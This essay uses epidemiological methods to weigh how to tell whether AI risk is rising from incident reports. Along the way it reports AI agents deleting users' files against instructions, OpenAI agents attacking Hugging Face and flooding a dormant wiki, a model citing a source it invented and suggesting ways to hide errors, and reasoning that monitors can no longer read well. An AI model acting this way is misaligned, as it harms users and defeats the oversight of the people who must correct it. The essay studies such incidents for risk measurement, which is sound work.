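# Detecting a rise in AI risk when no single incident proves it

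## What does it mean for a risk to rise when no single event proves it?

Incident monitoring means collecting reports of accidents, failures and near-accidents and tracking how their number changes over time. Aviation authorities and health services have done this for decades. The practice is newer in artificial intelligence, where public databases rely mostly on news stories and voluntary submissions. A single disaster, if it is bad enough, can establish that a technology is dangerous. But a danger can also grow through hundreds of small events, each with a plausible innocent explanation, and then the only evidence is the pattern they form taken together. Much of the reasoning about this problem comes from epidemiologists, who worked on it long before chatbots were deployed.

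### One deletion, several explanations

In September 2026 a software developer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent (an AI system that can run commands itself), to repair some programs he used to analyse stock-options data. He told it to work on copies and leave the originals alone. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, ten of the eleven repairs went smoothly. The last involved an old test copy of the project, which contained 614 "junctions", Windows folders that look ordinary but point to another place on the disk, in this case the live files. The cleanup followed these junctions and removed about 55,550 files in under two minutes, 48,218 of them originals.

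One explanation is that the agent mistook the junctions for ordinary folders. A second TechRadar article, *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, suggests a plain software fault of a kind human programmers also write. The agent's cleanup script had a safeguard against deleting linked folders, but it covered only the top level and left nested folders unprotected. The same article also raises the more worrying possibility that agents fix on a task and take any measure that completes it. In that case, the agent's goal differed from its user's, and it put finishing the job above the instruction to spare the originals.

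The half-working safeguard is evidence against the more worrying interpretation, since a system indifferent to the live files would have had little use for one. But ruling that interpretation out would require records that nobody outside has. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) traces agent failures to the system's design, its context and errors in how it handled information, and lists the records needed to tell these causes apart: logs of every input and output, the model's written reasoning, and the state of its tools. Public databases hold almost none of this. Even the written reasoning can mislead, because it does not always match the process that produced the action. The September event became public through a Reddit post that has since disappeared.

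Two other deletions from the same year look similar, but their reported causes differ, and a simple count of all three incidents would hide those differences. In April, a coding agent wiped the production database and backups of PocketOS, a rental-management company, in nine seconds. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, an intergovernmental body that runs a public monitor of AI incidents, attributed this to a misinterpreted routine task in its entry *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The company's owner disagreed, arguing that the agent had broken explicit safety rules and that his hosting provider was also at fault, as ACS, the Australian Computer Society, reported. In August, another developer lost his home directory during a test of deletion safeguards. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory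 while testing deletion safeguards* traces that loss to a variable name that the code used twice.

### What a group of events can reveal

Suppose someone has weighted a die so that six comes up one throw in four instead of one in six. A single six is only 1.5 times as likely with this die as with a fair one, so it is very weak evidence that the die is weighted. In a thousand throws, a fair die gives about 167 sixes, and the count typically varies from that by about 12 in either direction. The weighted die gives about 250, which is above the fair figure by roughly seven times that typical variation and would be overwhelming evidence that the die is not fair.

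The die's bias is evident only from the 250 sixes taken together. About 83 of them are surplus, but we can't tell which, because each looks exactly like a six from a fair die. Epidemiologists call the surplus as a share of the whole, here a third, an attributable fraction.

In *Perception of Climate Change*, the climate scientists Hansen, Sato and Ruedy (2012) used the same image for a real trend, writing that the "climate dice" had become more and more loaded over thirty years. Unusually warm seasons had always occurred, but they had become more frequent. In a companion brief, *The New Climate Dice* (2012), they called the natural variability of local weather probably the greatest barrier to public recognition of the change.

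Evidence from many events can also overturn an impression that single events created. In the 1960s and 1970s, several teams reported, largely from anecdotes, that apes they had trained could use language. In the most famous anecdote, the chimpanzee Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird". The psychologist Herb Terrace then documented and counted every interaction between his own chimp, Nim, and its trainers, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, retell this story as a warning to researchers who study "scheming", the covert pursuit by an AI system of goals its makers or users do not share. They do not dismiss the danger, but they argue that striking transcripts cannot support strong claims in either direction without a baseline, a control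 condition or a serious attempt at more ordinary explanations.

The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose described another problem in a 1984 lecture. He argued in *Sick Individuals and Sick Populations* that the causes of individual cases are a separate matter from the causes of the rate. If everyone in a population has the same exposure to a harmful agent, comparing the sick with the healthy will not identify the agent. It will only show what made some people more susceptible.

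Something close to this happened in July 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-5.6. Three developers described separate losses of files or data, and Ticong (2026), in *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*, noted that nobody had confirmed a single flaw as the cause. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux then reported the company's findings from "a handful" of cases, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026). Most often, the user had given the model full access to the machine with no sandbox (an environment that limits what a program can touch), and the model had tried to redefine the variable that stores the location of the user's home folder but deleted the folder itself by mistake.

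That pattern is useful, and it took several cases to see. Full access explains which users lost files, but comparing users of the same model can't show whether it deletes things more often than the old model did. That requires comparing the two models' deletion rates. According to HotNews.ro's *OpenAI admite că noul său model mai șterge din greșeală fișierele utilizatorilor*, one of the developers, Bruno Lemos, had been defending the model to colleagues and blaming the first victim's settings a few hours before it deleted his own production database.

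### Counting, and what a count is made of

BMJ's *Epidemiology for the uninitiated*, an introductory textbook, opens a chapter with questions such as "Is this disease increasing in incidence?" Answering it, according to the textbook, requires comparing two sets of rates. Making the same comparison for AI requires some vocabulary.

An incident is an event in which an AI system reportedly caused harm, nearly caused it, or acted against its user's intent. This definition is broad, and official ones vary. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found that the OECD and the European Union's AI Act count only harm that has occurred, while the AI Incident Database, a public archive built from volunteers' submissions, also includes near harm. There is also no agreed rule for where one incident ends and the next begins. The OECD's monitor filed the July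 losses of several developers as a single entry, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026). Another archive could reasonably have filed three entries, and its incident count would then have risen more steeply.

A risk indicator is any quantity that analysts can follow over time and expect to move with an underlying risk. The most common one is the number of recorded incidents. Exposure is how much people use a system, measured in miles, conversations, users or tasks. The rate is the number of events per unit of exposure. The recorded share is the fraction of events that somebody notices, reports and enters in the data. This share depends heavily on people. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative-AI cloud services in which humans rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents. The baseline is the level one would expect if the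 risk had not changed. The BMJ similarly advises doctors facing a suspected outbreak of a disease that is always present to estimate its earlier frequency before declaring an increase.

Three of these quantities combine into a count. If people run N tasks and each task produces r events on average, then N × r events happen. If a fraction s of those reaches the data, the data should contain N × r × s of them. In words:

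expected recorded count = exposure × rate × recorded share

The table works through an invented case, a coding agent observed in two successive years.

| | Earlier year | Later year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure (tasks) | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 | × 2 |
| Rate (deletions per task) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | none |
| Deletions that happen | 100 | 200 | × 2 |
| Recorded share | 20% | 30% | × 1.5 |
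| Expected recorded count | 20 | 60 | × 3 |

Recorded deletions have tripled even though the agent is exactly as dangerous per task as before. Use of the agent doubled and the share of deletions that were recorded rose by half, so the recorded total tripled (2 × 1.5 = 3). A newspaper could report this increase accurately and still leave readers with the false belief that the agent had become more dangerous per task.

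A flat count of incidents can hide a rising risk. If the rate of harm per task doubles while the share of incidents that get recorded halves, perhaps because deletions are no longer news, the count stays the same. Harm can also increase while the rate stays flat. In the table, twice as many people lose their files in the later year, which matters to them and to anyone who has to plan for it. "The risk is rising" can mean more harm in total or more harm per use, and people often misunderstand each other because they have not said which they mean.

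The identity also assumes that every record describes a real event. In an apparent typhoid outbreak described in the BMJ's advice, contaminated specimens had produced positive blood cultures in six patients. False records like these must be added to the product.

### Four questions for any claimed rise

Someone who claims that an AI risk has risen usually means that the rate of incidents has risen, but usually has only a count of them. The count can rise by chance, since real counts scatter around the expected number the formula gives. It can also rise because a larger share of incidents is recorded or because people use the system more. If these don't fully explain the increase, the rate has risen, but the cause might still be outside the AI system. For example, users may have started granting wider permissions or stopped keeping backups. The claim therefore also requires evidence that the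 rise is due to AI.

A well-designed comparison can go some way towards answering these questions. Before GPT-5.6's public release, OpenAI had GPT-5.5 and the new GPT-5.6 Sol each continue from the same points in its staff's coding sessions, in a simulated environment. An automated monitor then graded what they did. On its scale, severity 3 means misaligned behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Sol behaved this way more often than GPT-5.5. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* gives the highest rate in OpenAI's chart as 0.00251, about one task in 400.

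Both models faced the same tasks, so neither heavier use nor a change in users' habits can explain the gap. A difference in reporting is harder to rule out, even in this comparison. The monitor judged the models by their written reasoning, and in a separate test OpenAI found that Sol describes planned deletions more explicitly, which makes them easier to catch. OpenAI described that result as "increased observability, not necessarily increased incidence", and some of the severity-3 gap could have the same source. Ruling out chance requires many tasks. At a rate of one in 400, a thousand tasks yield two or three events, far too few to tell two models apart.

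The simulation has its own limits. When a grader model was shown a real session and a simulated one and asked to pick the real one, it chose the simulated one 42% of the time; perfect imitation would give 50%. OpenAI also cautions that its staff's tasks differ from the public's. Still, the simulation is much better evidence about the rate than the dramatic July complaints. The method can also detect improvement. OpenAI reported that in a later simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity behaviour as Sol.

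### Indicators that follow harm and indicators that precede it

The July complaints and the simulation also differ in when they became available. Complaints about lost files come after the loss, so they are a lagging indicator, as are injuries and insurance claims. A leading indicator changes, or at least may change, before the harm occurs. Sol's raised rate of severity-3 actions was a leading indicator for the public, because Transformer wrote about it before the model was released. By monitoring its own staff's use of Sol, OpenAI had also caught it wiping three virtual machines without being asked, after it failed to find the three that a user wanted deleted.

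Near misses are the classic leading indicator. For example, an agent issues a command to delete the database, but a permission prompt or an alert user stops it. Near misses are usually more common than disasters, so a change in their rate should show up sooner, and nobody has to be hurt first. But their link to harm can change. If a company adds a confirmation step before every deletion, some events that would have been losses become near misses, and the near-miss count goes up because the product got safer. If the company then asks users to report near misses, the count goes up again. We need to ask the same four questions of a leading indicator as of any other indicator, and we also need evidence that it still rises and falls with the harm it is meant to predict.

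Whether an event counts as harm or a near miss depends on which harm is being tracked. The loss of 48,218 files harmed the developer with the stock-options data. For someone worried about agents that control power grids or bank accounts, the same deletion is closer to a near miss, a minor instance of a failure that could one day do serious harm. Aviation and health care collect near misses systematically for this reason. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI, so the record consists mostly of actual harm that somebody chose to publicise.

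## Are more events happening, or are more being reported?

Most public counts of AI incidents are built from news stories. Somebody loses money or files, a reporter writes about it, and a volunteer or a program copies the story into a database. So the count can go up just because reporters become more interested in AI or the volunteers have more free time. Nobody knows what share of incidents each database records, so we have to check whether the way it collects entries has changed.

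### Where the entries come from

The AI Incident Database depends on a small group of people. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that by mid-2026 the database held 1,460 incidents drawn from 5,866 submissions, and that 123 named contributors had sent in 4,932 of those submissions, about 40 each. Most contributors send in articles they happen to come across, although some set up keyword alerts or use translation software to find cases outside the English-language press. Editors then merge reports of the same event and reject whatever doesn't qualify. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviewed an archive of a little over 750 incidents, so the database has nearly doubled in about two years. A few keen contributors joining or leaving could noticeably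 change a yearly total.

Entries also differ widely in how much harm they cover. In 2025, the AI Incident Database's editors added an investment fraud called Quantum AI as a single incident, although it had reportedly been running in many countries since about 2020. Other entries concern a single victim.

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how the monitor uses a news service and language models instead of volunteers. The news service, Event Registry, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an "event". Language models then sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents (which have caused harm), hazards (which plausibly could) and everything else. The models also label each article separately, and the event takes whichever label most of its articles received.

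Mengesha and colleagues counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the OECD's monitor, about ten times as many entries as in the volunteers' archive. Some of the difference comes from better coverage, and some comes from counting the same event more than once. The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that it is likely to treat later ones as a separate event. A death, the lawsuit that follows it and the settlement can therefore become three entries.

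Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD's data for American cases in which chatbots had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, a nearly tenfold rise. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. Nearly all of the apparent rise came from repeated coverage and articles about the trend. The remaining counts are still far too low to represent the true amount of harm, since most such conversations never reach a newspaper.

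OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines hazards broadly, which adds to its total. Its front page lists about 19,500 entries, including a plan by Nvidia and SpaceX to put an AI data centre in orbit and a former OpenAI researcher's warning that advanced AI could make asset prices collapse. The total also includes OECD's *Dramatic Surge in Deepfake AI Harms in 2025* (2025), an entry that summarises an article about the growth of deepfakes (synthetic images, video or voices that imitate real people).

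The OECD has also changed its method. It used older machine-learning techniques to choose entries until November 2024, and has since been relabelling those entries with language models. Until it finishes, a trend line that crosses that date may combine two different kinds of measurement.

A researcher's choice of database can change how common a harm appears to be. For *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,331 incidents involving children, after removing duplicates. Of these, 1,143 came from the OECD's monitor, 141 from AIAAIC, another public archive, and 47 from the AI Incident Database. Someone who used only the AI Incident Database would have had 47 cases or a few more.

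MIT's incident tracker uses a language model to sort the AI Incident Database's entries by cause, type of harm and severity. According to MIT, the model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two human experts agree with each other. The sorting makes the entries much easier to analyse, but it can't add events that the database's volunteers missed, and MIT warns that the tracker's trends are only indicative.

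METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI systems, keeps a catalogue called *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. It lists 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Eighteen came from METR's own tests, 24 from public documents and two from companies that shared them anonymously. Of the 24 public cases, 21 appeared in Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes about new models, so nearly half of the catalogue comes from one company's disclosures. Ranking companies by their number of entries would put Anthropic's models near the top for misbehaviour, when the company may just have published more. METR also selected which of its own cases to include. It found more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating and included the ones that seemed most interesting on a quick review.

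### What companies must report

A legal duty to report would reduce this dependence on journalists and volunteers, but such duties are still narrow in AI. Mengesha and colleagues reviewed the rules as of May 2026. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving "high-risk" systems to national authorities, and makers of the most capable general-purpose models must report to the EU's AI Office. Nobody has a duty to combine or publish these reports. The EU has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026).

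California already has a law on reporting AI incidents, and New York's takes effect in 2027. Both apply to only a handful of developers and cover catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a system. Neither requires public disclosure. Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction with a duty to report AI incidents as such.

These rules leave out some events, as an episode in September 2026 showed. Outside researchers found that OpenAI's agents had written roughly 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers. The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but the wiki episode fits neither category cleanly, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project,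 told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed in the United States so far would not cover such events either. As of late 2026, mandatory reports therefore do little to correct the public counts. Even when more reports arrive, outsiders may not be able to see them.

### Six filters between a harm and an entry

Mengesha and colleagues describe a series of six filters that an event must pass through to enter a database. Someone must detect the harm, and someone must recognise that an AI system played a part in it. A record must survive and reach a person who reports it. The database must then pick up the report, and the event must fit the database's definition of an incident.

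Each filter acts only on the cases that passed the previous one, so the recorded share is the product of all six pass rates. The table shows how many of 10,000 hypothetical harms remain after each filter if every filter passes 50% of cases, and if every filter passes 60%.

| Filter | Harms left at 50% each | Harms left at 60% each |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Detection | 5,000 | 6,000 |
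| Attribution to AI | 2,500 | 3,600 |
| Recording | 1,250 | 2,160 |
| Disclosure | 625 | 1,296 |
| Capture by the database | 313 | 778 |
| Scope | 156 | 467 |

The recorded count triples even though the same number of people were harmed. This happens because each of the six pass rates rose by a fifth, and 1.2 to the sixth power is 2.99.

Publicity can plausibly loosen most of the six filters at once. After a famous case, users are more likely to check their own files, suspect the AI system, save screenshots and contact a reporter. The reporter's editor is more interested in the story, and volunteers are more likely to come across the article. Only the definition of an incident is unaffected. In *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026), Daniel Atherton, an editor at the AI Incident Database, says the rise in the database's numbers partly reflects greater media scrutiny of AI.

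The same arithmetic also limits how much of a rise better reporting can explain, because the recorded share can't exceed 100%. If a database already contains half of all events of some type, better reporting can at most double the count. At a recorded share of 1.6%, as in the middle column, it could multiply the count by 64. So a rise in a well-recorded type of event is better evidence than the same rise in a poorly recorded one. Mengesha and colleagues give a fatal self-driving crash that a regulator investigates as an example of something likely to reach the databases. A much less likely case is a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes of a country where the press doesn't write in English. No claimant has the money to sue, no journalist covers it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having noticed the pattern.

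If the filters stay the same from year to year, the count will be too low but its trend will be right, because the same unknown fraction of events is counted each year. Mengesha and colleagues rely on this assumption when they compare periods. So it matters whether the filters have changed, and there is some evidence on each.

Incidents are detected only if someone is looking for them. The UK AI Security Institute had no purpose-built system for watching its own agent tests in real time, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, and in some of those tests the agents went beyond their instructions. Detection can also get worse. Fortune reported that OpenAI's evaluations of GPT-6 Astra found a substantial decline in how much the model's written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitor relied on, can reveal about potential misbehaviour. The drop in higher-severity flags from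 GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra probably reflects some real improvement, but it could also be partly due to the monitor missing misbehaviour it would have caught before.

Booth found that more than a third of the incidents in the AI Incident Database since 2023 involve an unknown developer. Atherton explained that when a scam circulates on Facebook or Instagram, the reports name Meta but not the tool the scammers used. The database has no entry for incidents in which nobody recognised AI's involvement, such as a phone call where nobody suspected the voice was synthetic.

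Records of incidents disappear, as the Reddit post about the 55,550 deleted files did. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes how the researchers who uncovered the wiki episode had to rebuild deleted pages from the site's edit history. Even a surviving record may stay inside a company. The Next Web cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leadership had known about the wiki for weeks and said nothing.

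Our World in Data, which republishes the AI Incident Database's figures, cautions that they probably undercount incidents in regions with less media coverage. By the end of 2022, the database's editors had received so many submissions outside their criteria that a backlog had built up, which is relevant to an odd feature of that year's data.

### The 2022 dip

The AI Incident Database took in fewer reports in 2022 than the surrounding years would suggest. *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024) attributes the dip to a limitation in data collection rather than a true decline in incidents. If so, the dip shows how a change in data collection can lower the count even when incidents have not declined. But the post, which is student coursework published on the database's blog, gives no evidence for this explanation and states that its results have not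 been peer-reviewed or replicated.

In December 2022, *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, by database staff McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), reported that a backlog had accumulated in the review queue. The backlog consisted of "issues", their term for submissions that did not meet the criteria for an incident, so it doesn't show that genuine incidents were waiting to be added. Limited intake is a plausible but unproven explanation for the dip.

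Comparing old copies of the database with the current one could test whether the 2022 shortfall came from limited intake. In January, Voice&Data's *What ChatGPT’s presence in AI incident reports signals for safety* (2026) reported an analysis that counted 346 incidents for 2025. Later figures gave 362, because the editors keep adding incidents to past years. If intake was limited in 2022, these late additions should have raised that year's count more than the counts for the years around it. The OECD's monitor offers a second check because it collects its articles separately, so a real decline in incidents should appear there as well.

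The answer matters because people often measure growth from 2022. Booth reports that incidents in which malicious actors used AI have risen eightfold since that year. If the archive took in only two-thirds of its normal number of reports in 2022, the corrected figure for that year would be 50% higher, and the rise would be a little over fivefold. For the dip to explain the whole increase, the archive would have had to miss seven-eighths of its normal intake. So the dip probably can't account for the rise in malicious use, but it does make the eightfold figure unreliable.

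### Comparing reports with other reports

Drug regulators have a similar problem. Doctors and patients send them reports of suspected side effects, but many cases go unreported and the regulators often don't know how many people took each drug. One of their methods avoids both unknowns by comparing reports only with other reports. They calculate what share of a drug's reports mention a particular reaction, and divide it by the same share for all other drugs. The result is the proportional reporting ratio, or PRR:

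PRR = [a / (a + b)] ÷ [c / (c + d)]

Here, a is the number of reports that link the drug to the reaction, and b is the number that link it to anything else. For all other drugs together, c is the number of reports of the reaction, and d is the number of reports of anything else.

Suppose a new drug has 200 reports, of which 20 mention liver injury, and all other drugs together have 10,000 reports, of which 200 mention it. The shares are 10% and 2%, so the ratio is 5. If a campaign then persuades doctors to report everything twice as often, all four numbers double and the ratio is still 5, which is a major advantage of this method. A common rule of thumb is to investigate further when the ratio is at least 2, there are three or more cases, and the result passes a statistical test to rule out chance.

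The method fails when publicity affects only one combination. If a newspaper story about liver injury from the new drug doubles only those reports, the drug now has 40 liver injury reports out of 220. Their share rises to 18% and the ratio to about 9, although no more patients have been injured. Drug-safety specialists call this stimulated reporting.

We can calculate the same ratio for AI. Of the 346 incidents in the analysis that Voice&Data reported, 179 involved deepfakes. Of the 132 fraud cases, 107 used deepfakes. Fraud therefore made up 60% of the deepfake incidents (107 of 179) and 15% of the others (25 of 167), which gives a ratio of about 4. Deepfakes may well be especially useful to fraudsters. But journalists may also be especially likely to report deepfake fraud, such as a couple losing their savings to a fake Elon Musk, and that could produce the same ratio.

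The OECD also reports incidents as a share of AI news, and these figures are less alarming than its raw counts. In a conference talk, OECD (2026) researchers reported that the number of AI incidents in the media was rising but that their share of all AI-related news events was stable. According to the OECD monitor's front page, incidents have fallen as a share of AI news.

This is useful evidence against the idea that the press has turned against AI and is covering more and more of its failures, but it is much weaker evidence about danger. AI news also includes product launches, investments and elections, and if coverage of those grows quickly, the share of coverage about incidents can fall even while harm per user rises. That share is also different from a rate of incidents per use, because the number of articles about AI is a poor measure of how many people use it or for what.

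The same caution applies to comparisons between types of harm. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, a working paper from February 2026, sorts the monitor's entries into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health, and tracks each theme's share of the coverage. Some shares grow, some shrink and some fluctuate. The shares are a good way to see where attention is moving, and a general increase in reporting should largely cancel out because all the themes pass through the same monitor.

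However, shares add up to 100%, so one theme's share can rise simply because reports about another theme fell. Imagine a monitor that collects 1,000 reports in a year, of which 100 concern chatbots and 500 concern misinformation. The next year, misinformation reports fall by half and nothing else changes. The total is now 750, so the chatbots' share has risen from 10% to 13%, although there are still only 100 reports about them. Something similar may have happened in 2025, when reports of AI-generated misinformation and discrimination fell, according to Booth. That alone would have raised the share of every other category.

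Shares can also mislead in the other direction. MIT's tracker shows that incidents caused by a lack of capability or robustness, such as a car failing to recognise a cyclist, made up a decreasing proportion of the AI Incident Database between 2021 and 2025. That share could have fallen without AI systems becoming more reliable, because the database also grew. Its yearly total rose from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), so a category with the same number of incidents in both years would have lost more than a third of its share. Anyone using shares should therefore check the counts too.

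### The disclosures of summer 2026

Stimulated reporting is hard to identify in a database whose entries come from thousands of unrelated people. It is easier to identify when a few companies hold most of the evidence and decide what to publish, as they do for the behaviour of AI agents in training and testing. In the summer of 2026, several cases became public within about two months.

The first was an attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out during a test (*OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, 2026). On 4 September the outside researchers published their findings about the German wiki, and the next day OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode. On 16 September the company released six more cases and new rules for what it would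 report, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. At least two of the six dated from May.

| What the AI system did | When it happened | When it became public | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cited a source that it had created itself | May | 16 September | OpenAI |
| Suggested ways to fabricate missing data or conceal errors | May | 16 September | OpenAI |
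| Broke into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 16 July | Hugging Face |
| Filled a dormant wiki with posts | At least some weeks before September | 4 September | Outside researchers |

The number of cases in the news rose from one in July to seven in September, but much of that increase reflects more disclosure rather than more incidents. Two of the cases reported in September happened before the Hugging Face attack, and the wiki episode happened well before anyone outside OpenAI wrote about it.

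The order of events also fits stimulated reporting. OpenAI held back the May cases for about four months and published them after one serious attack and one embarrassing discovery by outsiders. The wiki case became public only because the researchers went back through old edits to a site that almost nobody used, and other forgotten sites may hold similar traces. METR likewise says that because its catalogue relies mostly on public reports, it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or kept to themselves.

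OpenAI also lowered its threshold for disclosure. Under the new rules, an incident does not need to have harmed anyone or be part of a pattern, and the rules cover development and testing as well as public use. None of the six cases had significant consequences, so the company might never have published them under its earlier practice. The change helps outside researchers, but it also means they cannot compare the number of OpenAI's disclosures before September 2026 with the number afterwards. If other developers keep a higher threshold, comparisons between companies will also be misleading, because the company that discloses the most will look the worst.

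Events may have increased as well as reporting. The May cases show that misbehaviour was happening before the July attack, but not how often it happened in May or whether it became more frequent by August. Events and reporting can easily increase together, and reporting may even rise because events do, if companies start looking after they begin to see more problems. Sorting cases by the date they happened removes the bunching, but the resulting list still depends on which months somebody chose to search, and it may omit recent events that have not yet been disclosed.

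A developer could measure a trend much better from its own logs by taking an equal random sample of agent sessions from each month, running the same monitor over all of them and publishing the results whether or not they were alarming. That would hold detection and disclosure constant, so news coverage would not affect the results. The public record for the summer consists of eight cases, most of which one company selected. Even with perfect reporting, eight events over several months would be a small number from which to infer a trend.

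## Is the rise larger than chance would produce?

Even with perfect reporting, the number of AI incidents would vary from year to year by chance. A user may happen to have a backup, or an agent may mishandle a folder in December instead of January. Before asking what caused a rise, we need to know how large a rise chance alone could produce.

The most widely quoted figures come from Stanford University's annual AI Index, which publishes the AI Incident Database's yearly totals. The report's *Responsible AI* chapter (Reuel, 2025) gave 233 incidents for 2024, 56.4% more than the year before, which implies 149 for 2023. The next edition of the chapter (Stanford HAI, 2026) gave 362 for 2025 and fewer than 100 for every year before 2022. In *The Watchtower Imperative*, Williams and Scurrell (2026) interpret these totals as showing that documented harm is accelerating.

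### How much a count varies by chance

The standard starting point is the Poisson model, which assumes that events happen independently of one another and at a constant average rate. If the average is m per period, the probability of exactly k events is

P(k) = e^(−m) × m^k ÷ k!

In this model the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) equals the mean, so the standard deviation, which measures typical variation, is the square root of the mean. If we expect 149 incidents in a year, the total will typically be within about 12 of that number. The 2024 total was 84 higher.

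That comparison is slightly flawed because the 149 is also subject to chance. A better test uses the ratio of the two years' counts, 233 ÷ 149 = 1.56, and its uncertainty. On a logarithmic scale, the ratio's standard error is √(1/149 + 1/233), or 0.105. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, which means dividing and multiplying the ratio by 1.23 to get a range of 1.27 to 1.92. A ratio of 1, meaning no change, is well outside that range. The rise from 2024 to 2025 has almost the same ratio, 1.55, and a narrower interval of 1.32 to 1.83 because the counts are larger.

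If the Poisson model is right, chance did not produce either rise. This doesn't show whether AI became more dangerous, and Reuel attributes the 2024 increase to wider use of AI and greater public awareness. The model's assumption that incidents are independent is also doubtful.

### Why incidents come in clusters

A new model reaches millions of users on the same day, so a flaw in it can cause many losses in the same week, as seems to have happened with GPT-5.6. Fraudsters copy scams that work. A reporter who covers one death may look for similar ones. A volunteer can add a batch of entries to the AI Incident Database in a single weekend.

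Suppose that every underlying cause produces five entries. The 149 entries for 2023 then represent about 30 independent causes, and the 233 for 2024 about 47. A count of 30 causes typically varies by five or six, so the number of entries varies by about 27 instead of 12. Statisticians call this extra variation overdispersion. The variance is now five times the mean, and the interval for the first ratio widens to between 0.99 and 2.48, which barely includes 1.

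How large is it in practice? Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, measured it in the AI Incident Database's records of self-driving cars and deepfakes, and the answer depends heavily on what one counts. In monthly counts of news reports, the variance was 12 to 14 times the mean. When they counted each car incident once, in the month it happened, it was only 1.2 times the mean. Much of the difference is easy to explain. The car data contain 565 reports of 75 incidents, or about 7.5 reports each. If all the reports of an incident appeared in the same month, that alone would make the variance at least 7.5 times the mean. (The higher figures probably also overstate the clustering, because a variance calculated over several years treats any real rise as random variation.)

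The AI Index counts incidents, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to its monthly variation. But yearly totals have another problem, because some influences, such as an extra editor or a busy news cycle, last all year and raise every month's count together.

The negative binomial model allows for this. It keeps the Poisson model's random scatter but also lets the underlying rate itself vary from period to period, which gives

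variance = m + α × m²

The square root of α is roughly the proportion by which the underlying rate varies. For the variance to be five times the mean at 149 incidents, α must be 0.027, which means the rate varies by about 16%. I would not be surprised if press interest or volunteers' time varied by that much, and that would be enough to make the 2024 rise, taken alone, compatible with chance.

The two-year rise, from 149 to 362, is harder to explain by chance. For both counts to be compatible with an unchanged average, the underlying rate would have to fluctuate by about 31%. The count has also climbed for several years in a row, whereas random swings tend to reverse. The database's total has almost certainly risen by more than chance would produce, even though a single year's increase is less conclusive than the Poisson interval suggests.

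Some series don't need the more complicated negative binomial model. When Abraham and colleagues fitted both it and the Poisson model to the car incidents, the negative binomial was barely better.

### Adding up small excesses

Comparing yearly totals is a slow way to detect a rise, but a single month rarely contains enough events to be convincing. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart uses monthly counts to detect a rise sooner, carrying small excesses forward from one month to the next.

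Imagine a regulator who expects 4 incidents a month and wants to know if the level has risen to 6. The regulator first calculates a reference value:

(6 − 4) ÷ (ln 6 − ln 4) = 2 ÷ 0.405 = 4.93

Each month, the regulator subtracts 4.93 from the count and adds the result to a running sum. If the sum falls below zero, the regulator resets it to zero so that a long quiet period can't offset a later rise. The alarm level is 5.

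| Month | Count | Count − 4.93 | Running sum | Chance of a count at least this high if the level is still 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | +0.07 | 0.07 | 37% |
| 2 | 6 | +1.07 | 1.14 | 21% |
| 3 | 4 | −0.93 | 0.21 | 57% |
| 4 | 7 | +2.07 | 2.28 | 11% |
| 5 | 6 | +1.07 | 3.35 | 21% |
| 6 | 8 | +3.07 | 6.42 | 5.1% |

The sum passes 5 in the sixth month, although no month on its own is rarer than one in twenty.

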